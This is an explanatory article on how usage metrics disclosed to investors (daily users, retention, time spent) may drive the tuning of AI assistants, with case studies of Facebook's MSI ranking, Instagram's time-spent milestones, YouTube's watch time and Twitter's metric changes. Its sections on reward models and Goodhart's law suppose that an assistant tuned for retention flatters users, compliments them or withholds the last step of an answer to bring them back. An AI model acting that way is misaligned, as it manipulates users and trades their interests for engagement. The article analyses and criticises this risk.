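# How investor-facing usage metrics shape the behavior of deployed AI assistants

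## Usage metrics, the investors who read them and the tuning of an assistant

Usage metrics measure how many people use a product, how often they return and how long they stay. Companies that run AI assistants (conversational products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI) give some of these figures to investors. The same companies also decide how long the assistant's answers run, how readily it agrees with people and whether it closes with a question that invites another message. A common worry is that a company that has promised investors more users and longer visits will end up with an assistant that flatters people or keeps them chatting. Whether and how this happens depends on details of product analytics, securities law and machine learning.

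### What the figures count

An active user is a person who used the product at least once in a given period. Google's *User stickiness*, a help page for its analytics service, gives the usual periods: 24 hours for daily active users, 7 days for weekly and 30 days for monthly. Somebody who opens an app forty times in a day still adds only one to each count. Analysts read the ratio of daily to monthly users as a sign of habit. It would be 100% if everyone who used the product in the past month also used it in the past day. Snap's *Third quarter revenue increased 10% year-over-year to $1,507 million* (2025), an earnings release from the company behind the messaging app Snapchat, reported 477 million daily and 943 million monthly users, a ratio of 51%. AdNews' *Snap reports 'better momentum' in advertising* (2026) gave figures of 493 million and 971 million for the second quarter of 2026, again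 a ratio of 51%.

Session length is the time a user spends in one visit, and time spent is the user's total over a day or some other period. Time spent can be higher even when sessions are no longer. *Interesting facts from the Snapchat IPO filing* (metachris, 2017) reports from Snap's 2017 prospectus that users over 25 visited about 12 times and spent about 20 minutes a day on Snapchat, while younger users visited more than 20 times and spent more than 30 minutes. That works out to roughly 100 seconds per visit for the older group and 90 for the younger, so the younger users' visits were, if anything, shorter, even though they spent more time in total.

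Retention is the share of users who started in one period and are still active in a later one. Analysts compute it by following a cohort, a group of users who joined at about the same time. Geckoboard's *DAU/MAU Ratio*, a guide from a software vendor, recommends retention as a supplement to the daily-to-monthly ratio, which doesn't show which users are staying and which are leaving. A ratio of 20% could mean that 200 people use a product every day while another 800 tried it once, early in the month, and quit, or that all 1,000 people use it six days a month. People in the industry call all these figures engagement.

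### A thousand new users

Suppose 1,000 people sign up for a new assistant on the first day of a month, and nobody joins after them. 100 of them send it a message every day. Another 210 send messages on the first day and then on one fixed day each week, with 30 of them writing on each later day. Another 490 send a message on the first day and never again. The remaining 200 open the app on the first day but type nothing.

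The company could count people as active only if they sent a message, or it could count anyone who opened the app. The second rule counts more people because the app sends notifications. Each of the 210 weekly users taps a notification on one other day of the week, which adds 30 people a day. Of the 690 people who quit or never began, 280 also tap one once a week, which adds 40 a day. All of them close the app after half a minute without writing anything. People who do write on a given day make two visits of six minutes each.

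| On day 30 | Active means "sent a message" | Active means "opened the app" |
|---|---|---|
| Daily active users | 130 | 200 |
| Weekly active users | 310 | 590 |
| Monthly active users | 800 | 1,000 |
| Daily-to-monthly ratio | 16% | 20% |
| Retention, day 30 (of 1,000 sign-ups) | 13% | 20% |
| Retention, last seven days | 31% | 59% |
| Time spent per daily user | 12 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Session length | 6 minutes | 4.8 minutes |

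Both columns describe the same people and the same behavior. The looser rule raises day-30 retention by half and nearly doubles the weekly version. It lowers the average minutes per user because it counts half-minute visits, but total minutes for the day barely change, from 1,560 to 1,595. A company therefore has a reason to prefer the right-hand column if it wants to show a large user base, and the left-hand column if it wants to show long use per person.

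The software vendor Equals warns that a permissive definition will "likely" raise the daily-to-monthly ratio and so spoil comparisons between companies. Equals is right to say "likely", because a looser definition can also lower the ratio. If the notifications had brought nobody back, the looser rule would only have added the 200 lookers to the monthly count, and the ratio would have fallen from 16% to 13%. The ratio rises in the example because of the notifications, which don't make the assistant any better.

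### Where investors see them

A young company shows usage figures to a few investors in a funding round, usually in a slide deck. If it later sells shares to the public, it files a prospectus that sets out its finances and risks. Its executives then report results every quarter and take analysts' questions on an earnings call.

In February 2016, while still private, Snap let it be known that people spent 25 to 30 minutes a day on the app, according to Fortune (2016), which also reported revenue projections from a leaked pitch deck. Dotan and Efrati's *What Matters and What Doesn’t in Snap’s S-1* reported that the pitch for its stock-market listing would rest partly on user growth and engagement. On November 4, 2026, Snap's shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading when revenue and daily users both came in below expectations, according to *Q3營收不及預期 Snap股後重挫* (星島日報, Sing Tao Daily, 2026).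 Growth in daily users had stalled in nearly every market, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Snapchat posts modest user increase in Q3*. Because both figures disappointed at once, nobody can tell how much of the drop was due to the user count. Snap now treats monthly users, which number 977 million, as its main audience figure; a year earlier, its release listed daily users first.

Private companies can tell investors much less. In the United States, a company that sells shares only to accredited investors (mostly institutions and people with high incomes or more than $1 million in net worth) decides for itself what to tell them, according to *Private Placements under Regulation D*, a staff bulletin from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator. Most such companies file no quarterly or annual reports, and regulators typically do not review their offering documents.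 The antifraud rules still apply, so a figure must not be materially false or misleading. In the bulletin's example, the SEC charged a broker who had allegedly claimed that a private energy company had more than $2 billion in order backlogs, when the backlog never passed $42 million. Within these rules, a private start-up can announce a number of weekly users without ever telling the public what counts as use.

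Public companies file periodic reports, and these include a narrative section, management's discussion and analysis (MD&A), in which executives explain the numbers. In January 2020 the SEC issued guidance on performance metrics in that section, Release 33-10751, and the Federal Register (2020) printed it the following month. Daily and monthly active users appear by name in its list of examples. When a company presents such a metric, the SEC generally expects it to give a clear definition and the method of calculation, to explain why the figure is useful to investors, and to describe how management uses it in running or monitoring the business. A company that changes its method should consider disclosing, where the difference is material, what changed, why, and what the change did to the numbers. Sometimes it should recalculate the old figures as well. ("Material" means, roughly, that a reasonable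 investor would probably think it important.)

The wording is soft, full of "should consider", and the SEC did not define "active". A company with the thousand users above could publish either column, provided it explains its choice and the result does not mislead. In a footnote that is important for assistants, the SEC reasons that investors ought to see a company "through the eyes of management", so the metrics a company publishes should not differ materially from the ones it uses to manage operations or make strategic decisions.

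SEC staff have followed up on the guidance. In one exchange, reproduced by the legal news site JD Supra, they noticed that a company cited subscribers, unique users and churn (the rate at which customers leave) on its earnings calls. They asked it to discuss those measures in its MD&A or explain why it did not need to. The company agreed to add subscriber numbers, churn and average revenue per subscriber.

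Meta describes its user count in careful detail, but investors can't tell from it how many people use Meta's assistant, because the count combines four apps. Meta (2026) reported 3.60 billion "daily active people" for June 2026, up 3% in a year. Meta explains in its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter that this is an estimate of the distinct people who visited at least one of Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. It uses machine-learning models to match accounts to people, calibrates the models against user surveys, and puts the margin of error at about 3%, which is as large as the year's growth. It also discloses a change of method in late 2025 that it believes raised its estimate of the share of users who are only bots, spam or other rule-breaking accounts.

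The SEC may loosen some of these rules. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Atkins (2026) opened a review of Regulation S-K, which contains the MD&A requirement, so that companies can avoid disclosing immaterial information. In May the SEC (2026) proposed letting public companies report every six months instead of every quarter. This was still a proposal in late November, when a group of Wharton professors argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the agency overstates the benefits and understates the harms.

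### How a company tunes an assistant

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text. At that point it can continue a document, but it has no consistent style until post-training. In post-training, developers train the model to imitate good example answers. Then they have it write several answers to the same request and collect judgments of which is better from paid raters or from users who click a thumbs-up.

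People can't judge every answer, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgments. It takes a request and an answer and returns a score. In the common version, the difference between two answers' scores corresponds to the chance that people prefer one to the other. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a one-point lead about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. The assistant then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behavior.

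This procedure does not guarantee that the score measures quality. Developers can train a reward model to predict any reaction they can log, including whether the user sends another message or comes back the next day. Thirty-day retention is hard to use directly because it is a single outcome that follows perhaps hundreds of answers, and it is difficult to tell which of them contributed to it. A company that wanted to train for retention would probably use an earlier signal that tends to correlate with it.

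Before releasing a new version, companies often run an A/B test, in which they give randomly chosen users different versions and compare what the users do. Even a test large enough to detect a small gain in retention can miss a large increase in rare harms. Suppose 100,000 new users get the current assistant and 100,000 get a candidate, and day-30 retention is 13.0% for the current version and 13.4% for the candidate. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one such test in a hundred, so the team can be fairly confident that the candidate brings more people back. Now suppose the current version seriously harms 10 of its users and the candidate harms 15. That is a 50% increase, but with counts this small it could easily be due to chance, so the test wouldn't show that the candidate is more harmful even if the company counted these cases.

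A company that tries ten versions of an assistant and ships the one with the best retention is tuning the assistant for retention, slowly and by hand, even if no usage data enters its training.

Tuning an assistant to increase usage is risky because usage is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the good that the assistant does people. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. People do go back to products that help them, so visits and usefulness may well rise together as long as nobody is trying to increase visits. But there are easier ways to get a return visit than making the assistant more useful, such as sending another notification, complimenting the user, or leaving the last step of an answer for tomorrow. The harder a company tries to raise usage, the more of the increase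 is likely to come from these easier methods.

Time spent can be a misleading proxy for usefulness from the start, because it can be higher when an assistant does worse. If one user gets the right answer to a tax question in four minutes and another needs twelve minutes and three rounds of clarification to get the same answer, the second conversation adds three times as much to the metric. A company could count finished tasks instead, but minutes are much easier to log.

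### From a disclosed figure to a training signal

A usage metric reported to investors could affect an assistant's behavior in four steps. First, the company discloses the metric. Second, managers adopt it, or something close to it, as an internal target with a deadline and perhaps bonuses attached. Third, product teams turn the target into a launch criterion, so a new version ships if it raises, or at least does not lower, the metric in an A/B test. Finally, the metric, or a faster signal that correlates with it, becomes a training signal, and post-training moves the model toward answers that score well on it.

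Any of these steps may fail to happen, so each needs its own evidence. A prospectus or an earnings release establishes only the first. Evidence of an internal target would be a planning document, a pay plan or testimony from people who worked to it. Records of actual decisions can show that a metric was a launch criterion, most clearly where it conflicted with some other consideration. Showing that it was a training signal requires a technical paper or the company's own account of what its reward model predicts. Even then, somebody has to compare the assistant with and without the signal to find out whether it changed anything.

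Snap's early history shows how soon the evidence linking investor metrics to product decisions can run out. The company disclosed minutes of use per day in 2016. Fortune reported that its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, had said the year before that Snap internally paid more attention to that figure than to the number of daily users. This is decent evidence that an investor-facing metric also mattered inside the company, but it doesn't show whether Snap set a target for the metric or what it tested before a launch.

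It is also hard to tell whether investors influence a company's choice of metrics or simply see the ones it already uses. Under the 2020 guidance, a public company should publish the metrics it uses to run its business, so the same number would be likely to appear in a filing and an internal plan even if investors had no influence. Economists have models of why publishing a figure can change a firm's conduct, but showing that it did so at a given company requires more specific evidence, such as a target that moved after investors reacted or a manager who gave investors as the reason. Companies can also tune an assistant to usage data without any influence from investors. For example, a team may train on thumbs-up clicks simply because it has millions of them.

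## Time spent at Facebook and Instagram

In January 2018 Facebook told its investors that it had deliberately made people spend less time on its product. Outsiders can follow the decisions around that announcement in unusual detail, because a former employee, Frances Haugen, gave internal documents to the SEC and Congress, and because lawyers later showed others to juries. (The company renamed itself Meta in 2021. It also owns Instagram.)

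### Fifty million hours a day

In its earnings release for the last quarter of 2017, Facebook (2018) quoted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that changes such as showing fewer viral videos had reduced time spent by roughly 50 million hours a day. On the call with analysts, he put the cut at about 5% (*META Q4 2017 Earnings Call*). The two figures imply that people had been spending about a billion hours a day on Facebook. For each of the 1.40 billion daily users, the average fell by about two minutes a day, from roughly 43. Zuckerberg added that the company did not normally share time figures because they were not the best way to understand engagement.

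Facebook's daily users and monthly users (2.13 billion) had both grown 14% in a year. But the number of daily users was below the 1.41 billion analysts had expected, and in the United States and Canada it fell by 700,000 from the previous quarter, to 184 million. This was the first decline there in the company's history, according to Reuters' *Facebook forecasts rising ad sales despite dip in usage*. David Wehner, the finance chief, told analysts that the quality changes had contributed to the decline.

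The shares fell more than 4% in after-hours trading, then recovered during the call and were up 1.4% later that evening. SiliconANGLE (2018) reported that they were up 4% by the next day. Executives had explained on the call that passive video brings in less advertising money per minute than other uses of the feed, so the lost minutes had earned relatively little. Advertising revenue had grown 48%, almost entirely because the average price of an ad rose 43%, while the number of ads shown rose only 4%. Because investors received all this good news at once, the rebound is weak evidence of how they felt about time spent.

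An earlier fall in the share price is somewhat easier to interpret because it didn't coincide with an earnings report. On January 11, Zuckerberg announced a new way of ranking posts and warned that time spent and some measures of engagement would probably go down. The shares then lost 4.47% in a day, according to The Georgia Straight's *Facebook share price falls after Mark Zuckerberg overhauls news feed*. Facebook went ahead with the new ranking anyway. The 50 million hours came from earlier changes.

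Eric Sheridan, an analyst at UBS, asked on the January 31 call how Facebook would define success from now on. Zuckerberg answered that it would count the interactions that people reported as meaningful. He called it a myth that Facebook designed its feed to optimize for time, likes or comments, and said the company relied on a survey panel of thousands of people. Another analyst asked what share of daily users actively contributed. Wehner replied that the company did not report that figure separately.

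### Points for a comment

The new ranking used a measure called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. Mosseri was then head of News Feed, the scrolling page of posts at the center of Facebook. In *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018), he explained to the public that under the new ranking, the company would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and show those higher up. He told CNN at the time that Facebook had been slightly overvaluing time spent and undervaluing interactions.

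Inside the company, MSI was a points system. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* draws on internal notes to describe how staff built the first version in just over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also used experiments that had given some posts a few extra likes or comments to predict how many more posts the people who wrote them would make. The weights therefore reflected both what people valued and what got them to post again.

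| Action | Points at launch |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

The company then multiplied the points by a factor for closeness: 0.5 if the two people only shared a group, 0.3 if they were strangers. (The Wall Street Journal's account of the same system puts some event replies at 30 points.) If interactions between friends count in full, a family photo with 100 likes from friends scores 100. A post with 10 likes and a ten-comment quarrel scores 310 among friends and 93 among strangers. A comment was "significant" if it had at least five different tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a six-word insult scored the same as a six-word condolence. The score was a proxy for what Zuckerberg had promised investors, a count of interactions that people themselves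 reported as meaningful.

*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), the Wall Street Journal investigation, found a less public motive for the change. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, personal posts had been declining for years, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. The stated concern for well-being was not necessarily a pretense, since an employee in an internal training video gave both reasons and said that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

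In the company's own tests, MSI slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform declined as predicted, but a 2019 research note that Metz cites lists time spent looking at News Feed among the measures that rose. Both could be right, since the feed is only part of the platform and the tests may cover different months.

The same research note shows that staff watched usage closely. In April 2018 they found that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September they had chosen 11 countries where the feed would mix in more video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer increased sessions, and that ranking public content was a better strategy. Facebook had presented MSI to investors as more important than usage, but within about a year its staff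 were judging MSI by whether it increased usage.

Researchers inside the company also worried about what the points rewarded. One found in November 2018 that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments were more negative, and then found the same pattern at 13 other popular publishers and domains. Others wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Political parties in Europe told Facebook they had changed what they posted, and one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking.

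This evidence is uneven. The parties were estimating their own conduct and had an obvious reason to blame an algorithm for it. It is hard to tell from the click analysis whether anger draws clicks or divisive stories draw both anger and clicks. Facebook's tests on reshares are better evidence because the company changed the ranking and observed the result. One component of the ranking, "downstream MSI", lifted a post if the algorithm predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. When staff reduced that component in tests for civic and health information, less false content spread, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020.

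Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, then proposed extending the change to other topics. According to her April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but set a condition: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The memo is her own account of a meeting, but it is rare evidence of a usage metric being used as a launch criterion.

Facebook adjusted the formula over the years. It had already cut the "angry" reaction from 5 points to 1.5, and in 2020 it planned to cut it to zero. According to the proposal, staff had asked the communications department whether zero or half a point would be more "externally defendable". In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares for political content.

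Clegg (2021), then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, replied to the Journal's series in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, accusing the newspaper of deliberate mischaracterization. He argued that a company that declines a researcher's proposal because its drawbacks outweigh its benefits is not ignoring the research. That is fair as a general point, but he did not discuss the ranking change. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, did address it, saying that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, but the memos had made a much smaller claim. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, conceded more, saying that people will find ways to exploit any optimization and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage.

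### Instagram's minutes in court

The documents about Instagram became public through lawsuits over harm to children. In the first to reach a jury in Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman identified by the court as Kaley argued that Instagram and YouTube were designed to be addictive. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, questioned Zuckerberg on February 18, 2026.

*Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (Axios, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Lanier showed the jury a 2015 email in which Zuckerberg set a goal of increasing users' time spent by 12% in 2016. WYSU (2026) reported that another document contained a goal to increase the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, although the app requires users to be at least 13. Zuckerberg said he did not remember the context of an email from more than ten years ago.

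Zuckerberg did not deny that the company had set goals for time spent, but testified that it had dropped them. He had come to think that teams should not have "specific goals around time", according to California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*, which also noted that most of the documents focused on time spent dated from 2017 or 2018. He reasoned that people will do more of something if it is valuable, which economists who study self-control would not accept as a general rule.

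Lanier's best material against this testimony was more recent. *Takeaways*, by Duffy, Delouya and Miracle for CNN, reports that a 2022 document listed "milestones" for Instagram in which average use would grow from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, gives the same figures and specifies that they are per user per day. The planned increase is 15% over three years, or a little under 5% a year, much slower than the 12% Zuckerberg had wanted for 2016 alone. In another document Mosseri, by then the head of Instagram, wrote that short videos had pushed time spent to record levels, and that he had set himself a "stretch goal" of putting Instagram on course to overtake TikTok on that measure.

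Zuckerberg replied that milestones are not goals. He said they described what the company expected to see if it did good work, and that time spent was a proxy for how Instagram was doing against competitors. The two do differ, because a team isn't required to meet a forecast. However, executives who check progress against a forecast every few months can easily turn it into a target, and Mosseri himself used the word "goal". On this evidence, Meta may well have stopped giving its teams formal targets for minutes, but its executives kept tracking minutes, and at least one of them still wanted users to spend more time.

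On March 25, 2026, the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming Kaley. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. The judge, Carolyn Kuhl, denied the companies' motions for a new trial in June, and Meta filed a notice of appeal on July 7 (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). YouTube followed six days later (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). The verdict was about negligence toward one user, so it doesn't settle whether the milestones were goals.

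A second trial, in which a group of states is suing Meta, opened in Oakland on August 18. The exhibits included a 2016 email that gave "teen time spent" as Instagram's overall company goal, according to The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’*. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company consistently put profits ahead of safety. According to the headline of *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies* (Ortutay, 2026), the company also tied pay to keeping children online. A former employee's testimony about pay is weaker evidence than the pay plan itself would be.

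Before the jury could weigh any of this, Meta agreed on August 26 to pay $17 billion and add stronger child-safety measures, which ended the trial and settled the claims of 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

### One count for all the apps

Investors now get less data about Facebook's usage than they did in 2018. Meta stopped reporting Facebook's own daily and monthly users in its results for the first quarter of 2024, but continued to report daily active people, the combined count for its four apps.

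If ten million people quit Facebook tomorrow but kept using Instagram every day, the old Facebook-only count would drop by ten million and the combined count would not change. Outsiders could therefore miss a fall like the one in the United States and Canada in 2018. Meta has a reasonable case for the combined figure, because many people use several of its apps and it sells advertising across them. The figure is also convenient for Meta because Facebook, its oldest app, has already reached most of the people it can reach in the company's richest markets. The change should reduce investor pressure to keep up usage of any one app, and it makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a new feature, such as Meta's chatbots, changes how much people use the app it appears in.

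### Investors, advertisers and rivals

Even if Facebook had never sold a share, advertising would have given it a reason to want people to spend more time on it. Ads brought in nearly all of the company's $86 billion in revenue in 2020, and more time in the feed leaves room for more ads. But the company could give up two minutes per user in 2017 without losing much revenue, because those minutes earned less than average. Advertising therefore better explains why Facebook would want profitable minutes than why it would want as many minutes as possible.

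The documents link Instagram's time-spent goals most directly to competition. Mosseri named TikTok in his stretch goal, and Zuckerberg described time spent as a way to measure progress against rivals.

The case for investors' influence is weaker, and it depends on the metric. Facebook was setting internal goals for time spent by 2015, yet it told investors in 2018 that it did not normally share time figures, so it evidently didn't need to disclose a metric to set a target for it. The case is stronger for daily users. Investors received that number every quarter, analysts forecast it, and staff used it to judge whether the new ranking worked. But more daily users also meant more advertising revenue, so staff would probably have watched the number anyway.

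Investors also had little formal power over Zuckerberg, who controls a majority of the votes through a special class of shares. They could still affect the company through the share price, because Facebook paid its employees partly in stock. That stock cost the company $3.7 billion in 2017, so a lasting fall would have hurt many of the people who decided what to launch. The drop on January 31 lasted only a few hours, so it doesn't show what Facebook would have done if the shares had stayed down.

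## How YouTube, Twitter and Netflix replaced their headline numbers

In 2018 Facebook changed how it ranked posts but kept reporting the same user counts. YouTube, Twitter and Netflix replaced their headline numbers, and outsiders can compare what happened before and after each change.

### YouTube's billion hours

Until 2012, YouTube measured its success by views. Its engineering director, Cristos Goodrow, described the results in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). His team had tuned the site's recommendation software to maximize clicks. Someone searching for footage of a fight might see a thumbnail of a punch, click it, and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. The viewer might then try another video, and another, and the system counted each click as a success.

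On March 15, 2012, YouTube switched its recommender to watch time, the time people spend viewing videos. Views fell about 20% in one day, but as many people visited the site as before, and they spent more time watching. YouTube told video creators that it now favored videos that increased a viewer's total time on the site, including time spent on whatever they watched next. A three-minute video that started an hour of viewing could therefore do better than a ten-minute video that people left the site after watching. Later in 2012, YouTube also began ranking search results by watch time, according to Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views*.

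YouTube's change is strong evidence that a metric can change a product. The company changed the quantity that a machine-learning system was maximizing, and within a day people were watching different things. Goodrow remembered a call from a man who had quit his job to make misleading videos and now expected to have to go back to work. A reward model has a similar role in an assistant's post-training, so changing what it predicts should change the assistant's answers, though only after a new round of training.

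YouTube took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found. That was probably true of people who had been clicking on misleading thumbnails. But longer viewing also let YouTube show more ads, so the company had a financial reason to prefer the new metric whether or not it tracked happiness.

In the fall of 2012 YouTube's chief executive, Salar Kamangar, set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, roughly ten times the 2012 level. The Information reported that employees heard the goal would matter more than any other metric, including revenue, and guide every major decision. Susan Wojcicki, who became chief executive in 2014 when YouTube was a third of the way to the goal, thought such a clear objective would energize people, according to MediaPost.

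The team reached its goal in October 2016, partly through many small gains. *Marketing OKR Examples*, from the book-summary publisher Shortform, describes 150 changes that year that each raised watch time by about 0.2%, which would compound to about 35%. The team also sometimes accepted changes that reduced watch time in the short term, but only after estimating the loss. If this account is right, the team considered watch time in every launch decision but did not always put it first.

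Investors heard about watch time later. Google was telling them its growth rate by the earnings call for the last quarter of 2014, when it reported a 50% increase in a year, according to a transcript from Insider Monkey. In July 2015 it reported 60% growth. Its finance chief, Ruth Porat, called the length of viewing sessions "the most valuable metric of engagement", as AdExchanger reported. VODzilla.co's *Mobile viewing accelerates on YouTube* put the average mobile session at more than 40 minutes. Google's shares rose 13% before the market opened the next day, adding about $50 billion to its value, according to TimesLIVE's *Google's YouTube growth allays fears over Facebook threat* (2015). Watch time can't explain the whole rise, because Google had also beaten forecasts for revenue and profit for the first time in six quarters, and Porat had stressed disciplined spending.

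YouTube used watch time first as a training signal, a few months later as an internal target, and after that as a figure for investors. Investors' reactions to watch time can't explain why YouTube chose it, though their response in 2015 gave Google another reason to keep raising it. Google was also competing with Facebook, which reported 4 billion video views a day but counted a view after three seconds and declined to disclose watch time. Goodrow seemed frustrated that the press compared the two companies by views. YouTube (2017) publicly announced the billion hours the year after it reached them.

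### Asking viewers whether they were satisfied

By then YouTube had begun to supplement watch time. *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reports that critics inside and outside the company thought watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. In 2016, while staff were still working toward the billion hours, YouTube changed the recommender to "focus on satisfaction", which it estimated from viewer surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. It later added two internal metrics, total time on the site (including time spent reading and writing comments) and "quality watch time", which it was still defining in April 2019. Bergen and Shaw learned of both from anonymous sources, and YouTube would not say whether it had abandoned plain watch time.

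A survey can show that someone watched for an hour and regretted it, which a timer can't. But viewers who choose a channel because they agree with it will usually rate it well. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, pointed to Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, whose latest videos had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Opponents can also distort the ratings by organizing to dislike a video. Surveys of an assistant's users could have the first problem in particular, since people may be quite satisfied with an assistant that agrees with them.

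### Twitter's missing daily figure

Twitter, now X, used to report monthly active users and "timeline views", a proxy for how much content people looked at, to investors. At an analyst event in November 2014, its executives promised to raise monthly users from 284 million to 550 million in the intermediate term. They also said that daily users were 48% of monthly users in its top 20 markets, and that raising this ratio to 51% would correspond to $500 million more in revenue. The shares rose 6%.

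Twitter then stopped reporting timeline views, saying they no longer reflected its business, and did not replace them with a regular daily count. Analysts complained. In April 2015 SEC staff reminded the company to disclose any indicators its managers used that were material to investors. On that month's earnings call the finance chief, Anthony Noto, told analysts, "There's not one metric for engagement," and described the daily-to-monthly ratio as similar to November's. In July he reported that the ratio had fallen to 44%. The shares lost nearly 15% the next day, though Twitter had also reported that monthly users grew by less than 1% over the quarter, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse.

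Shareholders sued Twitter in 2016. In *Shenwick v. Twitter, Inc. et al*, the judge, Tigar (2017), let most of the case go ahead and set out the shareholders' allegations. They alleged that Twitter's managers had been tracking daily users as their main engagement metric and knew that growth had stalled. They also alleged that the company could raise its monthly count by prompting people with dormant accounts to log in, and that these people were more likely to leave again.

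A former employee added that managers had raised the limit on how many ads a user could see, to make up for weak user growth. Twitter had cited growth in "ad engagements" to the SEC as one of its measures of user engagement. People who see more ads may well click on more of them, so ad engagements could rise while use of Twitter stayed flat. At the end of 2014, ad engagements were up 70% from a year earlier.

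If the allegations are true, the monthly count affected which users Twitter prompted to return, and weak user growth affected how many ads people saw. But a judge has to take well-pleaded allegations as true at that stage, and no jury weighed them. Twitter agreed on September 20, 2021, to settle for $809.5 million but denied any wrongdoing (The D&O Diary, 2021), and the court gave final approval in November 2022. The settlement doesn't establish what managers knew, but it shows that a company can pay heavily when shareholders suspect it of hiding the metric it actually uses.

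### The purge of 2018

Twitter's shares fell much further in July 2018, after the company removed fake and abusive accounts. Twitter (2018) told shareholders on July 27 that it had 335 million monthly users, 1 million fewer than in the previous quarter, and that it expected to lose several million more in the next. Revenue had grown 24% in a year, and daily users had grown 11%. The shares closed down 20.5%, their second-largest one-day fall since the company's listing in 2013, according to the Associated Press (2018).

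The monthly count was 3.5 million below forecasts, according to PhoneArena's *Twitter next to be spanked by Wall Street*. Twitter estimated that its own decisions had reduced monthly users by more than 3 million, which would explain most of the gap. Besides the purge, these decisions included not paying phone carriers in some countries to let people use Twitter by text message, and making changes to comply with a new European privacy law. Twitter gave no separate figure for the purge. Suspending many of the accounts did not lower the count, because they had already been inactive for over a month or Twitter had caught them at sign-up. The safety work also held back usage indirectly, because Twitter had moved engineers to it from projects meant to increase usage.

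The cleanup only partly explains the fall in Twitter's share price. Twitter also forecast that adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit, would fall from $265 million to between $215 million and $235 million in the next quarter. Facebook's shares had plunged the day before, which may have made investors nervous about all social networks. Still, the falling user count seems the most likely main cause, given how well revenue had done. Executives at other companies could reasonably have concluded that removing fake users lowers a company's share price when investors are watching a count that includes them.

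Twitter continued the purge, and by the end of 2018 its monthly users had fallen to 321 million. Twitter (2019) attributed the decline partly to its safety work and partly to sending fewer email notifications, which suggests that some monthly users had been coming back only because of an email. In February 2019 it told shareholders that after the next quarter it would report "monetizable daily active users" instead of monthly users. In April Twitter (2019) published the definitions of both metrics together.

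| Measure | What it counted | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline views, until early 2015 | A proxy for how much content people looked at | How many people were looking |
| Monthly active users, until early 2019 | People who logged in at least once in 30 days, through Twitter's site or apps, text messages or registered outside apps | How often they came |
| Monetizable daily active users, from early 2019 | People who logged in on a given day through Twitter's site or an app able to show ads | Users of text messages or ad-free apps, and people who came only on other days |

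Twitter's counts of monthly users and monetizable daily users both excluded people who read tweets without logging in, and neither measured time spent. Someone who spent three hours a day on Twitter through a third-party app that showed no ads counted as a monthly user but not as a monetizable daily user.

The new count began at 126 million, 39% of the monthly figure. Twitter pointed out that it could have published a larger number, since many companies also counted people who saw no ads. But monetizable daily users had grown 9% in a year while monthly users had fallen about 3%, and AdExchanger's *MAUs Are Falling, And Twitter’s Going To Stop Reporting On Them* accused the company of having something to hide. In Twitter's defense, it had published the growth rate of daily users since 2016, and had already called that rate its best measure of success in the letter that preceded the 2018 crash.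 Its last published monthly figure, for the first quarter of 2019, was also up 9 million from the quarter before, to 330 million.

Investors' reaction to the switch was unclear. Twitter's shares fell 7% before the market opened that day, but TheWrap's *Twitter Finally Reports Daily User Base, Posts Strong Q4 Revenue Growth* attributed the drop to a weak forecast.

The new metric only partly removed the penalty for cleaning up accounts. Twitter's decisions about text messages no longer affected its headline number, but a fake account that logged in through the website could count under either definition, and Twitter acknowledged that the purge was also slowing growth in daily users. The switch also gave Twitter more reason to encourage a daily habit, because an email notification that brought someone back for a minute now counted them for only that day instead of the whole month.

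### Netflix without a subscriber count

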